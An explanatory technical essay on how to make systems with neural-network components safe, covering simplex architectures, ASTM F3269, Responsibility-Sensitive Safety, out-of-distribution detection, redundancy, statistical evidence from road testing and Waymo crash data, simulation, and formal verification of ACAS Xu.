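A learned component will make errors however good its training data is, but a system can be safer than its learned component if the rest of the design keeps those errors from causing harm. Some aircraft already protect human pilots from their own errors and incapacity in this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

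The same arrangement can protect against a neural network's errors. The safety proof covers the rescue system, so it does not get harder as the network becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues add that a rescue system should increase confidence in safety without entirely replacing confidence in the main controller.

### The simplex pattern

Engineers call the basic design the simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper. The design has three parts:

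1. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally operates the machine. Nobody has verified it.
2. A baseline controller is simple enough to verify and can keep the machine safe.
3. A switch, also verified, transfers control to the baseline controller when necessary.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the baseline controller need not do the same job as the advanced one. A delivery robot's baseline controller, for example, might only brake.

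The switch has to act early enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore define a set of recoverable states, R, in which the machine is safe and the baseline controller can keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out what they have to prove. First, if the baseline controller takes over in a recoverable state *x*, the machine must stay in recoverable states from then on:

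$$x(t_0)\in R\;\Rightarrow\;x(t)\in R\quad\text{for all }t\ge t_0$$

Second, the advanced controller must not be able to take the machine out of R before the switch acts. A common method is to shrink R by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the machine runs between checks.

A car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks the car ten times a second, the advanced controller could accelerate at, say, 2 m/s² until the next check. By then the car would have travelled another 2 metres and would need 40.8 metres to stop. The switch must therefore act once the wall is less than about 42.8 metres away. This assumes that the car measures its speed and distance correctly and that its brakes respond immediately.

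A large margin makes the baseline controller take over more often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to give the advanced controller more freedom by calculating the recoverable region for the current context and choosing among several baseline controllers. Their design kept a system safe when they injected faults and when the advanced controller was a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

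Engineers can also use a filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing over control. If a robot's network outputs too high an acceleration command, the filter reduces it. According to Jäger and colleagues, such filters have to solve an optimisation problem during operation and can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM International standardised the simplex pattern in 2017, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the accepted aerospace development process, such as a neural network or a commercial part whose source code is unavailable. The standard surrounds the function with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks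 incoming data.

The designer sets two limits. Suppose a drone must never fly above 120 metres, and its monitor triggers a recovery at 110 metres. The standard distinguishes four outcomes:

- The drone stays below 110 metres, and the complex function remains in control.
- It passes 110 metres, the recovery function brings it back down, and the complex function resumes.
- It stays between 110 and 120 metres under the recovery function.
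- It passes 120 metres, which means that the protection has failed.

If the drone climbs at 5 m/s, the ten metres between the limits leave two seconds to detect the problem, switch and stop the climb. The standard requires designers to account for all such delays.

They must also determine where the protection works, which the standard calls coverage:

$$D_{RTA}=\Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Bigr)\cap\Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Bigr)$$

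The first bracket contains every condition in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The second contains every condition in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. The designer may use the system only in conditions that are in both brackets. If the drone can detect that a strong gust is pushing it off course but has no recovery function that can keep it safe, it is not allowed to fly in strong gusts.

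Nagarajan and colleagues say that the protective parts need the integrity level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines what this means for the most critical functions. If the protection meets DAL A, existing aviation practice lets the learned function drop to DAL C, but no lower. Engineers must also show that the monitor detects every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that separating the two could meet the last condition, but find it unclear whether a learned function can reach DAL C or whether a monitor can detect all its failures. F3269 is meant for functions with no such assurance, so following it may not be enough where a failure would be catastrophic.

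### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three authors worked for Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, so the goal is a car that never causes an accident. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

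The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

$$d_{min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{accel}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{accel})^2}{2a_{min,brake}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max,brake}}\right\}$$

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* is the speed of the rear car, *v<sub>f</sub>* the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at *a<sub>max,brake</sub>* while the rear car accelerates at *a<sub>accel</sub>* until it responds and then brakes at only *a<sub>min,brake</sub>*.

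Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² until then and brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.125 metres to stop, and the front car needs 25. The minimum distance is therefore

10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres,

or about 40.4 metres, close to what the familiar two-second rule gives at this speed.

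If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that starts with a safe gap and follows this rule never hits the car in front, because each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies versions of the rule for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. The proof doesn't depend on how the car plans its route, so a programmed check can apply the rule to a learned planner.

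The proof does depend on the assumed braking values, as these variations on the example show:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |

A car that stays 40.4 metres behind another can therefore crash if its own brakes are weak or the car in front has unusually good ones. Assuming the worst makes the car safer but obstructs traffic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values.

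Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list many reasons why the real values vary, including slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes. Brake tests in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) varied even with a single disc and pad, because friction depends on operating conditions such as temperature. A distance that is safe on an icy hill would be so much longer than necessary on a dry, flat road that few people would want the car. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, each with its own limits and proof. The car then has to recognise which region it is in.

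Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula can require too little distance, because it assumes that the cars are closest once both have stopped. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear car takes half a second to respond and does not accelerate in that time, the formula requires a distance of 21.25 metres. But the rear car gains 23.5 metres on the front car before it has slowed to the same speed, so it crashes. They add a term to the formula for such cases.

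Even a corrected formula depends on correct perception, since it cannot keep the car away from something the sensors missed. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a learned model that estimates how much grip the front car has. If the estimate is too low, the car behind underestimates how hard the front car can brake. In the main example, estimating this braking at 4 m/s² instead of 8 would reduce the required distance from 40.4 metres to 15.4. One remedy is to use the worst-case value whenever the model's uncertainty is high, but Fenn and colleagues note that this fails when the model is wrong but reports low uncertainty.

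The engineering association IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider in a set of driving scenarios. It does not require developers to use RSS. According to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors, and following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and road users, and that a 2025 guide, IEEE 3321, helps developers apply the assumptions. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers, a smaller role than RSS's inventors wanted for them.

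### Out-of-distribution detection

A system can also stop relying on a learned component when the component receives an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data. The component's own confidence does not reliably identify such inputs, so researchers build separate detectors that score how unfamiliar each input is. A score above a threshold triggers an alarm, and the system can switch to a fallback or use the reject option.

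Researchers often report FPR95, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines as the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. *RUNA* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 9.95% for a system trained on driving images and tested with unfamiliar objects from one photo collection, and 16.85% with objects from another. Under this definition, the detector found about 90% and 83% of the unfamiliar objects, with false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. On a more general set of photos, it found about 69%.

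On a road where one object in a thousand is unfamiliar, these rates would produce about 55 false alarms for every correct one. Among 100,000 objects, the detector would find 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise false alarms on 4,995 familiar ones. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts.

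*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the same name, FPR95, for the share of normal inputs that cause an alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. A score of 10% then means that 10% of normal inputs cause false alarms, not that the detector misses 10% of anomalies, so a manufacturer has to check the definition before comparing products.

Other scores average over all thresholds, although a product uses only one. *RAPT* (2026), which tests detectors for humanoid robots, sets the threshold so that only 0.5% of normal episodes cause a false alarm. At that threshold, its detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. The lead was smaller on the averaged score because several earlier methods did well overall but missed many anomalies when false alarms had to be rare.

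An object detector can also miss a person entirely, in which case there may be no detection to score as unfamiliar. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that the usual metrics do not count such misses, so a good FPR95 does not mean that a car will notice every unfamiliar object. *TRIM* (2026) looks for missed objects in the network's internal activity instead of its output.

### Redundancy and splitting integrity levels

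Safety engineers often use two or three components for a function that one could perform. ISO 26262 also lets them split a high integrity level between sufficiently independent parts. For example, they can meet an ASIL D requirement with two parts at ASIL B, or with one at ASIL D and one at QM.

How the integrity level is split between a learned component and its monitor determines what must be shown about the learned component. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests pairing a neural network for an ASIL D function with a monitor at ASIL B. Under the standard's scheme, the network would also need to reach ASIL B, and the standard has few methods for showing that it does. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) instead assigns the full original level to the monitor and treats the network as having no safety role. This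 is easier to justify, but only if the monitor can prevent the harm without relying on the network.

Splitting also requires that the parts do not fail together. Two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same image. Networks trained separately on similar data may be affected by the same gaps and labelling errors in that data, and a pedestrian who is hard for one network to detect is probably hard for the others too.

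Suppose a car has three detectors that each miss 7% of pedestrians and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of images. The table compares a case in which all their errors are independent with one in which none of their training sets contained snow. In the second case, all three detectors miss every pedestrian in the 5% of encounters that happen in snow, and their other errors are independent.

| When the car brakes | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared blindness in snow | False alarms, independent errors |
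|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, used alone, reports a pedestrian | 7% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Any of the three reports one | 0.03% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| At least two of the three report one | 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.0003% |

If the detectors' errors are independent, braking when any detector reports a pedestrian reduces misses about two-hundredfold. Most of that benefit disappears if the detectors miss the same pedestrians. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore require diversity, which can mean different kinds of input or different models, data and development teams. Different sensors seem safer, since separate teams could all overlook the same condition, such as snow.

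Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, apply the idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. They propose a separate encoder for each kind of sensor, such as a camera or lidar (a laser scanner). Each encoder translates its data into a shared internal representation, so the car could continue with the remaining sensors if one failed. They compare this design to splitting integrity levels.

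Kirchner and colleagues report no measurements for their proposed concept and leave verifying the encoders' independence to future work. All the sensors share the later stages, so an error there could affect every one. In the implementation they describe, the lidar data are even merged with the camera image before a single network processes both. This design could help the car cope with a broken camera, but it does not provide the independence required to split an integrity level.

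### Morikawa and Matsubara's five concepts

Monitoring and redundancy are two of the five technical safety concepts in Morikawa and Matsubara's early catalogue. The other three rely on evidence about the learned component itself. Morikawa and Matsubara scored each concept from 0 (best) to 3 for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining, and added up the scores.

| Concept | What developers do | Total |
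|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | Add an independent monitor that can stop the component or substitute a safe output | 7 |
| Redundancy | Run three or more diverse components | 11 |
| Assessment of the development process | Document and justify each step of training | 7 |
| Measured rate of dangerous failures | Show that dangerous outputs are rare enough for the integrity level | 5 |
| Proven in use | Collect a long record of operation, for example a year, without changing the component | 5 |

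The scores are rough, and they measure cost and effort rather than how much safety each concept provides. The two concepts rated lowest in cost and effort still have very demanding requirements. For SIL 3, the measured failure rate would have to be below one dangerous output in 40 million. A component proven in use cannot be retrained without losing its record. Morikawa and Matsubara considered monitoring the most applicable in practice, despite its hardware cost.

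### Can a monitor judge perception?

A monitor apparently has to find a pedestrian itself to tell whether a camera-based neural network has missed one. If the monitor can do that reliably, the car hardly needs the network, and if the monitor uses another network, somebody has to verify that network too. Fenn and colleagues point out that many detectors of out-of-distribution inputs are themselves learned. They also cite an argument that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's, because the main system has more resources.

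The objection is weaker when the monitor has a simpler task. The system that rescued the F-16 could compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so it did not need to recognise anything in a camera image. Maps do not show pedestrians, however, and a radar that reports every obstacle helps only where it is acceptable to brake for all of them.

A monitor can also check whether a network's outputs are consistent over time. Yang and Wang tested such a monitor in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to detect a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. When glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it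 had been tracking had disappeared. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per run, with 95% confidence.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang used the same rule to define a failure and to build the monitor. In the two failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A monitor that depends on earlier detections also has nothing to compare if the network never detects the person.

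Another design, described by Fenn and colleagues, enlarges the box a network draws around each detected object so that the box is certain to contain the whole object. The proof requires the original box to overlap the object at least slightly, so the method protects against inaccurate boxes but not against missed pedestrians. To detect those, the car needs a separate source of information, such as another sensor.

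### When stopping is not safe

A monitor is useful only if the system can reach a safe state. A robot arm can usually stop, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a truck that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Moving to a stopping place can also be dangerous, as when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

Yang and Wang distinguish systems that can stop from those that must continue on a backup or with reduced performance. A car might slow down and leave more space, while an aeroplane needs a backup that can fly it until it lands. Fenn and colleagues note that the backup may perform worse than the learned function, especially if engineers added the learned function to do something conventional software could not. How good the backup must be depends partly on how often it takes over. A limited autopilot may be acceptable for a few minutes a year, but not if false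 alarms activate it on every flight.

F3269 also allows a person to be the backup, which works only if that person is present and has time to take over. If no backup can keep the system safe in a particular condition, F3269's coverage rule excludes that condition, even if the learned component performs well there.

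## How much testing or proof is needed

Better data, monitors and backups can make a system fail less often, but its developer still has to show that it fails rarely enough. The most direct way is to run the system for a long time and count the failures. If the target failure rate is very low, this takes too long to be practical.

### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a car has a constant probability λ of a fatal failure in each mile, independent of what happened before. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is

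$$(1-\lambda)^n\approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

A tester who wants confidence *C* that the true rate is below λ needs a test that a car with rate λ would pass with probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e<sup>−λn</sup> equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

$$n=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the test has to cover about three times the average distance between failures at the target rate.

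*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and finds that 275 million miles without a death would be needed. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so just under 4 million miles without one would be enough.

Aviation's requirement is much harder to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote the usual requirement for airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. A test would need 3 billion flight hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The requirement does not cover software faults, so nobody has to run this test on software. IEC 61508 is less consistent. According to *Software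 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

The test also fails many safe cars. A car as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even a car ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. A single death does not prove that the car is worse than a human driver, but it extends the test to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

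These figures hold only if the conditions and the software stay the same. If a company with 100 test cars releases new software every month, each version covers about 1.8 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage supports only a claim that the rate is below 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier versions count only if someone can argue that the new version is at least as safe, but retraining can change a learned component unpredictably.

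The calculation is still useful as a best case, because a safety claim that fails when every mile is counted as evidence will also fail in practice. A researcher who works on these methods points out in a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that companies still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

### Counting what was known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In practice, developers do hazard analyses, reviews and component tests before road testing. Bayesian inference can combine this earlier evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one.

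Conservative Bayesian inference can be used without a fully specified prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) applies it to automated cars. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering target. Of all the priors consistent with this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

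Let *a* be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the target *t*, and let *b* be the higher rate that the car must be shown to stay below. After *n* miles without failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least

$$\frac{a\,e^{-nt}}{a\,e^{-nt}+(1-a)\,e^{-nb}}$$

In the worst case behind this formula, a car that meets its target only just meets it, so a clean record is as unlikely as it can be for such a car. A car that misses the target has a rate just above *b*, which makes a clean record as likely as it can be for a dangerous car.

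Take *b* as the human death rate and *t* as a tenth of it. The miles needed for 95% confidence then depend heavily on what the assessor believed at the start:

| Initial confidence that the car meets its target | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

With 90% initial confidence, the test is just over a quarter as long as Kalra and Paddock's, but with 50% it is longer. The method therefore shifts much of the burden of proof from road testing to the initial confidence, which no experiment can measure. Testing cannot fully replace that confidence either. If the assessor wants to claim that the car meets the target *t* itself, *b* equals *t*, and the formula gives the initial confidence *a* however far the car drives.

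### When the records leave out the kind of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the effect of missing detail in test records. Its example is a runtime monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car's planner continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason. Some logs record which failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

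The paper proves four theorems, which cover logs with and without that detail and assessors with weaker and stronger prior knowledge. Its worked example uses made-up targets and no fleet data. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor errs at most 1.09 times in ten billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in a slightly looser limit. If the monitor never fails, all four theorems require the same number of decisions.

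After one failure, the amount of further testing needed depends on what the assessor knows about it. Suppose the monitor makes a mistake after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to get back to 95%. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was, and has evidence that neither kind can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵, needs about 10¹³ more. If 10,000 cars each made ten decisions a second continuously, the first assessor would wait about a day and the second more than three years.

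Without evidence about each kind of failure, the second assessor could never regain confidence after a missed danger. A monitor might meet its target because it never misses a danger and all its rare errors are needless interventions. The assessor has no evidence against this, so under the most sceptical prior, every monitor that meets its target is like that. One missed danger then shows that this monitor does not meet its target.

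So an assessor who treats all failures alike, perhaps out of caution, can end up far too optimistic. When the log does not record failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of them and using the lowest result. Recording the types is not simple, because if the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened had the car not braked, usually in a simulation.

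They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing failure-free record first raises confidence and eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean either that the monitor is reliable or that conditions stayed easy. The results apply only between significant software updates, and nobody has yet calibrated the link between errors per decision and injuries per mile.

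### The record of driverless fleets

Driving on public roads now provides far more evidence than any test programme. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. That is almost the distance required by Kalra and Paddock's test, but it does not pass the test, because the miles come from many software versions and at least one of the crashes involved a death.

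Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same counties. Its own crash data come from reports required by US regulators, and the human data come from police records and traffic counts. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

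The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurance industry's research institute, made its own comparison in July 2026, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and non-crashes from the federal files, which left 736 crashes on public roads, from several companies. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved a Waymo car without a driver.

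| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with any reported injury | Those a person would typically report |
| All cities | 82% fewer than human drivers | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
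| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more, on few miles |

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile on these streets than the average human driver. The results for single cities vary much more, partly because the human crash rates differ so much. Waymo's own injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

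Part of the difference in injuries arises because driverless cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among crashes above a certain severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%.

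Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, because most companies don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. This comparison covers every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

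### Which drivers, and which crashes

The average human driver is the usual baseline for positive risk balance, and many critics consider it too easy to beat. Streetsblog (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing, but still an unpleasant concept. Waymo says that a crash rate for sober drivers alone is hard to calculate, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used recent car models as a baseline. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than for those cars and 92% lower than for all human-driven cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Koopman and Widen argue that even if robotaxis drive better than people, total deaths could rise if they draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

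A dispute in New York shows how much comparisons of the worst crashes can depend on a few cases. According to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries at 1.5 times that of the city's taxi and Uber drivers. The Waymo rate came from three crashes. In one of them, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), a human driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone, and one of the struck cars bumped an empty Waymo.

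Excluding that crash would reduce the ratio from 1.5 to 1.0, but a fair comparison would then also have to exclude crashes that weren't the taxi drivers' fault. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is also wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. The researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. The current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record encouraging but still says robotaxis should be compared with professional drivers, which is reasonable if robotaxis would replace them.

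Waymo has had about three serious crashes, while its own benchmark implies that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know".

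A good safety record is also evidence only for the kinds of roads where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data come entirely from urban roads mapped in advance. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after its cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had provided little evidence about how the cars would handle freeway construction zones.

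### Simulation

A simulator can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the automated car crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated cut-ins. Cut-ins would then cause one crash per 10 million miles, a rate the developer can estimate from a few thousand short simulations.

The result depends on the accuracy of both factors. If drivers in a new city cut in twice as often, the crash rate doubles. If the simulated brakes grip better than real ones, the figure of one in 1,000 is too low, however many simulations the developer runs. The total also omits crashes in scenarios that nobody thought of.

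Simulation is therefore better at finding dangerous systems than at certifying safe ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only 6 of 14 required competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The simulator would have to be extremely inaccurate for a system with these results to be safe. The tests also exposed previously unknown dangerous scenarios.

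A simulator needs to be more accurate when it is used to support a safety claim. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the original driver ran a red light, avoiding the crash mostly shows that the software stops at red lights. The study provides some of the little evidence about deaths, but its results depend on how Waymo modelled the other road users.

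In November 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for judging whether a simulator can be trusted. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of assessment: how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The last is important because a simulator that accurately reproduces braking on dry roads can still be useless for testing cameras in fog. The standard supports new United Nations rules that require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible, but it does not replace those rules or guarantee that testers choose the right scenarios.

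### What a proof about ACAS Xu covers

Testing checks a network's behaviour on a sample of inputs, while formal verification proves a property for every input in a defined range. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original version looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

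Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores "clear of conflict" and four turns, weak or strong and to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 neurons, each of which either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. If we fix which neurons output zero, the whole network is a linear function that standard methods can check, but 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm avoids most of these by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially. The paper also proves that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

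One property says that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved it for 42 of the networks, for every input in this range:

- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- It is flying almost directly towards the drone.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

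No finite number of tests could establish this. But the range is narrow, and at these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. The property also permits any turn, including one in the wrong direction, and applies to a single piece of advice rather than a whole encounter. Another property was false. If the previous advice was a weak left turn and the other aircraft is far above or below, a network should repeat that advice or report no conflict. The algorithm found an input for which the network did neither. Finding such errors may be as valuable as the proofs.

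Newer tools check most of these properties in seconds or minutes. In the annual competition for such tools, the best have also proved properties of image networks with millions of parameters. Those proofs mostly concern tiny changes to particular images, and are much easier for networks that developers trained with verification in mind. The tools cannot yet prove that a property holds for every image a large network could receive.

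### Robustness and perception

The usual property for image networks is robustness. For a chosen image *x*₀, the tool proves that the network *h* gives the same answer for every image *x* in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount ε:

$$\max_i|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;h(x)=h(x_0)$$

A robustness proof shows that a model's output stays the same for every image that differs from the original by less than a set limit. This rules out errors caused by sensor noise or deliberate pixel changes within that limit, but it does not show that the original output is right. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof guarantees that it also misses her in every image within the limit.

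The neighbouring images are also very similar to the original. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, ε is 2, and a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 40) stands in front of a pale wall (brightness 200). If she appears one pixel further to the left, the pixels at the edge of her coat change by 160, so the proof no longer applies, although any person would see the same scene. Snow, a turned head or an umbrella changes the image far more. Even if a developer proves robustness around all 10,000 images in a test set, those proofs may not cover an image of the next pedestrian.

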